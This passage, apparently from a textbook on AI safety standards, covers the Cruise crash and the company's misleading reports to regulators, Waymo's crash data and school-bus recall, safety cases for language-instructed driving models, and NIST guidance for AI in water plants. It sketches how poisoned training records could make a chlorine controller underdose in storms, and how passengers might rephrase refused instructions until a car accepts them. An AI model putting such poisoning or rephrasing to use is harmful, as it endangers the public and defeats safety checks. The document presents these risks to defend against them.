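The standards overlap, and one incident often needs analysis under several of them. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave deliberate attacks to a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

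The software had classified a frontal impact as a side collision. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side collision, which makes sense when two cars have scraped each other. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one of the cameras showed the woman's legs while she was under the car, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

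No component had broken, so this mainly fell under ISO 21448. The hazard analysis needed to cover what the car would do if it was wrong about what it had hit. A driver who felt such an impact would normally get out and look, but the car had no equivalent step before moving. A car that has just hit something should pull over only if it has strong evidence that nobody is underneath it, even though a taxi that stays in its lane can block an ambulance.

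Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still in such situations. It estimated that the old software could have caused a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance that a fleet would meet the problem in 5 million miles of driving is between

$$1 - e^{-5/100} \approx 5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 39\%.$$

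Road testing was therefore likely to miss it. Engineers had a better chance of finding it in advance by simulating what happens after a first impact, including cases where the car misjudges that impact.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The next day, Cruise staff met state and federal officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play the video and rely on it to show what had happened. Internet problems interfered with the video in some meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

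California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had chosen and paid, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with them that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. Earlier that year, California's utilities commission had imposed a penalty of $112,500, and in September NHTSA had imposed one of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.

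These penalties were small for GM, which had spent billions of dollars on Cruise, but losing the permits did far more damage. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company never resumed a driverless passenger service. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts more emphasis on the crash itself. It describes the crash as one of two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down a driverless programme. The other happened in 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian.

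Cruise had a software remedy within weeks, but an update could not fix how the company reported to regulators. To report properly, a company needs a named person with the duty to give every regulator the worst known facts in writing, even when the investigation is incomplete. A safety case under UL 4600 could include the claim that the company will do this, supported by evidence such as rehearsals with a staged crash.

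### Waymo's crash record

Waymo describes a safety case whose top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company breaks hazards down by vehicle hardware, driving behaviour and operations, sets acceptance criteria, and tests every new software release against them. A separate analysis examines whether this process is adequate. But "unreasonable" has no numerical definition, Waymo chooses the criteria, and it has published its approach rather than the complete argument and evidence. Outsiders can check the results on the road much more easily than the safety case.

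The newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such crashes with a reported injury than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives its figures for crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault, and adds approximate 95% intervals. We calculated these from Waymo's crash count using an exact Poisson method, treating the human rate as known.

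| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
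| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Almost half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear. In most of these, another driver probably hits the taxi from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

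Waymo counts 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is a 95% reduction, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99% by the same method. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show that a system matches human drivers, but their calculation assumed no deaths and an unchanging system. Waymo's figures pool every software release since the service began, so the average could stay good for some time after a dangerous new release.

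The totals also don't show which groups benefit. Seven crashes that injured pedestrians are far too few to break down by age or skin tone, and so too few to show whether the gaps found in tests of pedestrian detectors persist on the road.

### Independent checks of the benchmark

Teoh and two colleagues did their own comparison of Waymo cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report almost any contact, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions from all operators and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

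Waymo's rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (60% to 75%). The reduction is still about 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's miles in each city. This weighting accounts for the fact that human crash rates differ between cities and that Waymo's miles are distributed among them differently from human drivers' miles.

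This is good independent evidence of fewer crashes overall, but it is inconclusive for people outside cars. Waymo had three qualifying crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human rate (interval 0.38 to 3.69), and one with a pedestrian. Waymo's claims about both groups therefore rest mainly on its own, larger analysis.

In San Francisco the reduction was only 35% by this method, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but much of the gap comes from the benchmark crash rate for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the city's human drivers. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this would raise the rate to $1.27/0.68 = 1.87$. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, which is 3.6 times the corrected rate. In Phoenix and Los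 Angeles, the two sets of benchmarks agree to within about 2% after the same correction.

The likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Waymo's choice is more sensible in principle, because dense streets have more crashes, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on how well the weighting works. Against the benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower, which is still a large improvement but well short of 90%.

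Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless crashes across several operators caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on anyone being in its car, have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a strong argument that empty cars do not account for the whole benefit, though they may still account for part of it.

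Crashing less often than the average driver does not prove that a driverless taxi is safe enough, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also compares its software in simulation with a sober driver who is watching the road. This is a stricter test, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate cannot be calculated.

For other companies, the comparison is impossible because they don't publish enough mileage. The federal crash data are also easy to misread. Jang found that Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", whereas Cruise listed "remote", so a researcher who selects only "none" gets almost entirely Waymo crashes. The companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read them, it recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the automated car had hit the other party, apparently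 because it followed the company's wording. IIHS concludes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Its researchers want NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every operator.

### Stopping for school buses

A driverless fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a dangerous error. Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses in September 2025, and the company explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software determined that they were in the bus's way.

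Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously wrong by itself. The danger came from their combination, and the tests before release did not catch it. The main events followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent update |
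| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the fleet |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked |

Monitoring recorded the fault, but Waymo's engineers recognised the pattern only in October, when they analysed a rise in such cases. The committee ordered the update 38 days after the first case, and the whole fleet had it after 56 days. By then police had issued 12 citations. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for its investigation, so the regulator learned of the problem from the press before Waymo filed a recall. According to NHTSA, the car in the incident that prompted the investigation turned across the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off.

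The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had already updated. The company found no collisions related to the fault. Its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That rate is useful for estimating risk but is a poor acceptance criterion, because parents and legislators expect every vehicle to stop and one faulty software release affects thousands of cars at once.

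Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Waymo also tested the software with the Austin school district's buses in December. Its vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally, and the district had confirmed 24 violations by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

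The 12 January case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

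The November update could not prevent this, because the car had stopped correctly and a human assistant told it to go. A wrong "no" from an assistant can kill a child, whereas a wrong "yes" delays the taxi by perhaps a minute. Waymo could reasonably require a second assistant to confirm a "no", or keep the car still for as long as its cameras detect a stop arm.

### Whether the update worked

NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The update therefore did not end the problem. It may still have made violations less frequent, because the fault had existed for only about eight weeks before the fleet was fully updated, and the period afterward was much longer.

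If there were 20 violations in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.8. The total is withheld from NHTSA's public filing, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. That is encouraging, but police issue citations only for violations that someone sees or a camera records, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The number of encounters with school buses is again missing. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would support a violation rate below one in a thousand. Waymo's fleet may meet that many buses quickly, and its cars record their surroundings,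 so the company should be able to publish the result.

Waymo has acted more cautiously with other faults. After problems in freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it had found the causes. NHTSA records that the company began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway trips from 25 June. For the fault described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In both cases, it narrowed the operational design domain first and relied on new software later. Waymo could have done the same for school buses by keeping its taxis off school routes at the start and end of the school day. It would have lost some fares but protected children while it checked its update.

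Another investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. The Waymo car may not have broken any traffic rule, but it is harder to judge whether it should have driven more slowly past double-parked cars during school drop-off.

As of December 2026, the school-bus query is open and has produced no finding. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times its present fleet. If the violation rate per mile stayed the same, the number of violations would grow with the fleet.

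### When one model drives

Waymo's engineers could trace the original school-bus fault to a change in one function and correct how the software weighed that function's result. That would be harder with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. VLA models also accept instructions in ordinary language and can describe what the car is doing.

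The developer of such a model cannot build a safety case in some of the usual ways. SMIRK's team could set a limit for missed pedestrians because a separate detector passed its detections to a fixed braking rule. A VLA model may not have a separate detector, and retraining it to behave better near buses could change how it overtakes cyclists. Its written explanations are less helpful than they seem because the same model produces them, and the developer has to test whether they match what the car does.

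The instructions also create a new hazard. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RAISE, for arguing that a car handles such requests safely. The paper applies RAISE to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

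The method begins with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use, which rates severity, likelihood and controllability. Yu and colleagues list nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing, and work out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They then add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

The results go into two templates for a safety case, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. The developer breaks each main claim into a claim for every situation, such as a junction, until each can be supported with evidence. A list of forbidden phrases is not enough, because the same words may belong in either template. "Turn left" is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a cyclist is coming the other way.

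Both templates are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first one. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and the car rejects 99% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million instructions, it would carry out 10 dangerous ones and refuse 19,980 harmless ones. Passengers who are refused that often may learn to rephrase a request until the car accepts it, which would make the 99% rejection rate less reliable.

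A driverless taxi can create danger by refusing a passenger's instruction. The passenger may be telling it to stop because a door is open or a child has run behind the car. Yu and colleagues leave safe events out of their risk assessment because they consider them free of hazard, so their method assigns no severity to ignoring such a warning. They accept safe instructions partly because SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator. For a real taxi, the argument for accepting these instructions would have to start from the harm to people.

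The method also calls for building the argument first and then searching the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. A developer in a hurry could settle for a test that already exists. It would be safer to write down, before searching, what test result would disprove each claim.

Yu and colleagues present a partial safety case and do not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. Their study therefore illustrates how to structure a safety argument but does not establish that the model is safe. They plan to cover ambiguous and hostile language next. A good first test would be a passenger who is late for work and says, "The bus is empty, drive on."

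## US critical infrastructure: a voluntary framework for operators

A US water utility that lets AI control its chemical dosing has to meet the rules on water quality, but no federal rule deals specifically with the AI. The main guide is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector and left them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

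### Four functions and seven characteristics

The framework defines risk much as Guide 51 does and divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: leaders set policies, assign responsibility and decide how much risk the organisation will bear.
- Map: a team describes the system's purpose, setting and users, lists the possible harms, and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: testers choose metrics and evaluate the system before and during use.
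- Manage: the organisation ranks the risks, responds to them, and plans for incidents and shutdown.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 72 subcategories. Each describes a result, such as a documented estimate of an impact's likelihood and size, but doesn't prescribe a method. Organisations may apply only some of the subcategories, in any order, though most would start with Map after setting up Govern.

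The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be valid and reliable, safe, and able to withstand attacks and recover from failures. People should be able to find out who is responsible for it, how it works and why it gave a particular result. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others. The characteristics can conflict, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls for balancing them but gives no formula.

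Because the framework is general, NIST supplements it with profiles. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a profile applies the framework's functions to a specific setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources.

The framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Organisations should follow their sector's existing limits and define a reasonable tolerance where none exist. NIST acknowledges that where people cannot settle on a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply.

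### Chlorine at a water plant

An invented example shows how much work this leaves to the operator. A plant treats river water with chlorine, which kills microbes. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water, and the rest is the residual:

$$\text{residual} = \text{dose} - \text{demand}.$$

The plant aims for a residual of 1.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Ordinary river water has a demand of 1.5 mg/L, so the right dose is 2.7 mg/L. After a storm, the river carries more organic matter, which raises the demand to 2.5 mg/L. A learned controller predicts the demand from the water's flow, temperature and cloudiness, then sets the pump.

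If the controller's training data included few storms, it may keep dosing for ordinary water, and the residual will fall to 0.2 mg/L, generally the minimum US rules allow in water leaving a plant that treats river water. Disinfection depends roughly on concentration multiplied by contact time, so this water gets about one-sixth of the intended treatment.

**Govern.** The utility makes a plant manager accountable for the controller, and its executives accept responsibility for the risk. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends separating the people who build a model from those who verify it. At a small utility, the builder is probably a supplier and the verifier may be a single engineer with other duties, so the utility may need outside help.

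**Map.** The team lists who could be harmed. Too little chlorine is most dangerous for people with weak immune systems. People far from the plant are also at greater risk, because chlorine decays in the pipes. If half of it disappears every day, a residual of 1.2 mg/L at the plant falls to 0.15 mg/L in a district that the water takes three days to reach. A controller that lowered the residual at the plant to 0.8 mg/L to save chemicals would leave that district with 0.1 mg/L. The plant's average would still look good, so the team should treat each district as a data slice.

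The Map function also includes an estimate of likelihood. The team can multiply the number of storms per year by the chance that the controller underdoses in a storm and the chance that the safeguards then fail:

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.005 \text{ per year},$$

or one failure in 200 years.

**Measure.** Each of these numbers needs evidence. The plant's records show how many storms occur. Engineers can test the controller by replaying data from past storms and comparing its doses with the demand the laboratory measured. By the rule of three, 60 independent storms without a dangerous dose support the 5% figure, and 300 successful tests of the safeguards support the 1%. At ten storms a year, the replay needs six years of records.

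The multiplication also assumes that storms don't damage the safeguards. Mud could foul the instrument that measures chlorine just when the controller needs checking. If the safeguards fail in 10% of storms instead of 1%, the estimate becomes one failure every 20 years, so the engineers have to test the instrument in dirty water.

### A written shutdown rule

The Manage function includes assigning responsibility for switching off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. A utility could claim to have done this by writing "The operator may disable the controller at any time," but that rule would do little to help an operator judge whether a strange reading is serious.

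*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the NSA (2025) and other security agencies released on 3 December 2025, gives more specific advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the group. The document covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. It contains no values for a chlorine pump, so the values in the following rule are hypothetical.

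| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI controller requests a dose outside 2.0–5.0 mg/L | A separate limiter on the pump blocks the request |
| A second chlorine analyser reads below 0.6 or above 2.5 mg/L for 5 minutes | The plant switches to a fixed dose; the operator tests a sample by hand |
| The two analysers differ by more than 0.3 mg/L for 10 minutes | The plant switches to the fixed dose; a technician checks both |
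| Flow, temperature or cloudiness leaves the tested range | The plant switches to the fixed dose immediately |
| The plant switches three times in 30 days | The AI stays off until the manager and an independent engineer approve a restart |

The second analyser matters because the AI controller uses the first. If the first reads 1.0 mg/L too high, the controller will keep the true residual at 0.2 mg/L while the display shows the target of 1.2 mg/L, and monitoring based on that display would not reveal the error.

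The fixed dose should be safe in the worst conditions in which the plant might need it. A dose of 3.7 mg/L leaves a residual of 1.2 mg/L in storm water and 2.2 mg/L in ordinary water. Customers might notice the taste, but the water stays disinfected. Failing safely in this way uses some of the chlorine that the AI would have saved.

The rule also has to cover water that the plant treated before the switch. If water takes 30 minutes to flow from the pump to the analyser and the alarm has a further 5-minute delay, a plant that treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour produces about 580 cubic metres of underdosed water. The operator needs somewhere to hold it and a way to add chlorine before it reaches anyone.

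Finally, people must still be able to run the plant without AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose their manual skills. The utility could schedule one shift a month without the controller, which would also test the switch.

### Poisoned records and silent updates

The power-grid team dismissed altered inputs as extremely unlikely, but an attacker can influence a controller in other ways, such as data poisoning. An attacker with access to the plant's records could reduce the chlorine demand recorded during storms by 1.0 mg/L. A controller trained on those records would learn to underdose during storms.

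The damage would barely change the average error. If 1% of the records come from storms, an error of 1.0 mg/L in all of them adds only 0.01 mg/L to the average. Test data from the same records would contain the same false values, so the controller would seem accurate even when tested on storm records alone. The plant can guard against this by keeping some laboratory results on a system that the control network cannot reach and testing the controller against them.

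Centralising operating data for training creates another risk, because attackers can use the data to plan more targeted damage. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant sends data out without giving the AI system permanent access to its network. This works well for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance. A dosing controller must also send commands back, so the utility should run it on site and restrict it to the one pump it controls.

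A supplier's update can also change the controller's behaviour, even without an attack. It might improve predictions on most days but make them worse in storms. The pump would keep running and the software would report no fault, so the change might go unnoticed until the next storm. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the utility may not even know that it was updated.

Under the guidance, operators should negotiate contracts that give them details of the AI features, the power to disable them, and a list of software components. Suppliers should also disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice. These terms are useful but do not include advance notice of every model update. A list of components does not replace that notice, because the same component can behave differently after retraining. The utility should therefore add a clause that bars updates without its approval, test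 each new version on the recorded storms, and run it in shadow mode before it controls the pump.

CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that, even with such precautions, AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices.

NIST is developing more guidance on attacks. NIST (2025) released a preliminary profile on AI and cybersecurity that covers protecting AI components, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft by Hamin (2026), classifies attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A team could use this classification to check a claim that attacks are unlikely, because the team would have to consider who could reach the training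 data as well as who could alter a live signal. The draft focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December, according to NIST (2026).

Utilities also need conventional security, because an attacker who can command a pump directly does not need to deceive a model. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision of its general guide, now covers water and wastewater systems. The comment period ended on 30 November.

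### A profile that exists only as a plan

A profile could fill the gap between general outcomes and a usable shutdown rule. On 7 April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, written by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile would cover all infrastructure sectors, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among them.

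The examples range from plant monitoring and autonomous robots to AI agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves. These agents would need particularly careful limits, because one that isolated the wrong part of a network could stop an attack on a water plant but also cut the operator off from the pumps.

Sheh and Stanley list several reasons to treat control systems separately. Operators need predictable behaviour, explanations, and systems that lose performance gradually and fail safely. They also have to work with old equipment spread over large areas. An office can switch off a faulty AI assistant until the supplier repairs it, but a water plant has to keep producing safe water with its controller switched off. CISA and ASD's ACSC found that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office and business computing, so they give these operators limited help.

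The profile would also help operators communicate their requirements to suppliers, which may be its most useful function. A small utility has little influence over a large supplier, but the supplier would find it harder to refuse hundreds of utilities that put the same clause on model updates in their contracts. Those contracts would make the framework binding on suppliers, even though it would remain voluntary for utilities.

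NIST's concept note, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, invited operators and suppliers to join a group that would give feedback. As of December 2026, no draft of the profile appears to have followed. The note contains no thresholds, test methods or model clauses that a plant could use now.

NIST is also revising the 2023 framework. It had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for changes sooner. These include removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice NIST has added to its *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST describes the revision there as in progress and gives no publication date.

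The order could affect several subcategories, including one that calls for diverse teams and another that calls for assessing environmental effects. Its effect on the fairness characteristic, which the order does not name, is less clear. Whatever the final wording, a water utility has a safety reason to check each district separately, because one district can get almost no chlorine even when the average dose error is low.

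In another order, issued in September 2026, President Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's November draft on attacks therefore refers to "SI systems". Because "superintelligence" normally means an intellect beyond human abilities, an operator might wrongly conclude that the guidance does not apply to a chlorine controller.

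### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

The best public evidence on risk assessment in these sectors is about federal agencies. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess that sector's AI risks within 90 days and then every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked all of them against six activities that it had drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) gives these results:

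| Activity | Fully addressed | Shortfall in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two left out parts, such as sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 were partial and one did not address the activity |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not address the activity |
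| Match those ways to risks | 0 | Seven were partial and ten did not address the activity |

Only one assessment identified how likely a risk was. The agencies could therefore name threats and suggest remedies, but they had no sound basis for deciding which threat to address first. For example, a water agency with money for one project could not tell whether to spend it on a second analyser at every plant or on protecting training data.

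The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. Much of the fault lay with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose template left out likelihood and the level of risk. DHS fixed several gaps in August 2024, but GAO found that the new template still did not fully cover either. DHS agreed to add further guidance by the end of March 2025.

It is unclear whether the agencies ever used it. They were due to submit their second assessments at the end of January 2025, but AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* reports that on 20 January the new administration rescinded the order that required them.

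GAO reviewed reports by agencies, so the results do not show how well individual utilities manage their AI. The lack of data is partly excusable, because nobody can count failures of a type of controller that few plants have installed. An agency can still give a range, as the water plant can with its estimate of one failure in 20 to 200 years, and explain which missing fact would narrow it.

There is much less evidence from operators. DHS found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the sector assessments, mainly in functions that were already partly automated. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) shows that the water sector's information-sharing body passed the security guidance to its members within a day, but it doesn't show whether any utility changed a contract or a control system. The guidance works through an assessment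 of an AI system for generator maintenance at a fictional organisation. No published study appears to compare operators that use the NIST framework with those that don't.

Experience with NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary, suggests that this will be hard to correct. PubKGroup's *Agencies Haven't Gauged Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Thoroughly, Says GAO* reports that most sectors had taken steps to adopt that framework, but none of the responsible agencies had developed an adequate way to measure adoption. Agency officials said this was because the framework is voluntary.

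### Computing risk from behaviour

Better templates would improve estimates made before a system enters service. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) criticise the NIST framework and similar standards for a different limitation, arguing that they organise people's work but do not infer risk from how a system behaves. The criticism is accurate, although NIST did not intend to write an algorithm. The framework's Measure function includes monitoring in production, and the operator has to decide how to turn the measurements into a level of risk.

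CENTRY is a proposed method for doing this continuously. It defines risk as the expected harm,

$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega),$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ and $L(\omega)$ the harm it causes. The method cannot observe these quantities directly. Instead, it estimates how much of the risk comes from the data, the computing hardware and the model.

The software updates the estimates in a repeating cycle. It predicts how the system and its surroundings will behave, measures the prediction error, infers which component could explain it, and learns from the result. It represents rapid changes separately from slow ones, so that a single storm need not look like a lasting decline in the controller.

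A simplified calculation shows how one observation can shift suspicion. Suppose a water plant's residual drops unexpectedly on a dry day, shortly after a supplier's update. Before looking at the weather, engineers gave a 60% chance to a gap in the training data, 10% to a slow computer and 30% to a faulty model. A data gap would cause such an error on a dry day only 5% of the time, and each of the other two faults 50% of the time. Multiplying the figures and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives

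$$\text{data } 13\%, \qquad \text{hardware } 22\%, \qquad \text{model } 65\%.$$

The engineers should therefore examine the update first. CENTRY would learn such relationships from operation and then adjust how the data, hardware or model is used to bring the risk back within a budget.

The budget has a weakness. The paper assigns a limit $B$ to each component but adopts a criterion for their total:

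$$R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)} \le B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}.$$

If the limits are 2 for data, 1 for hardware and 2 for the model, the total limit is 5. Estimated risks of 4, 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 4.9, so they would pass a check on the total even though the risk from data is twice its limit. A plant would need to enforce each limit separately as well as the total.

Someone also has to put numbers on the harm and the budget, a judgement NIST leaves to the organisation. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the method needs this calibration for each field and that behaviour alone may not identify a unique cause. Their basic version also leaves out human oversight and the deployment setting.

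Rare events are another difficulty, because months of dry-weather data provide little information about how a controller will dose in a flood, however sophisticated the calculation. If CENTRY received its data from the faulty analyser, it would get the same perfect 1.2 mg/L reading as the operator.

Banerjee and Raju support the method with an illustrative example and mathematical proofs. The proofs, which include results on staying within the budget and on the delay before detection, each depend on stated assumptions. Banerjee and Raju do not report a trial on a working plant, so there are no field results on missed failures or false alarms. A utility could first run such a method alongside its fixed thresholds, without letting it change the controller, and see which detects planted faults sooner.

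### Resilience and the case for voluntary rules

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, argues that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper calls for operators and governments to build in resilience now, before AI becomes so embedded that changing course is too costly.

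The paper also points out that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, while the suppliers of these services increasingly rely on AI. If a water plant's controller runs in a distant data centre, a power cut there could disable the controller, and a water shortage could in turn affect the data centre's cooling. The fallback therefore has to work without an internet connection. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will also be available to step in.

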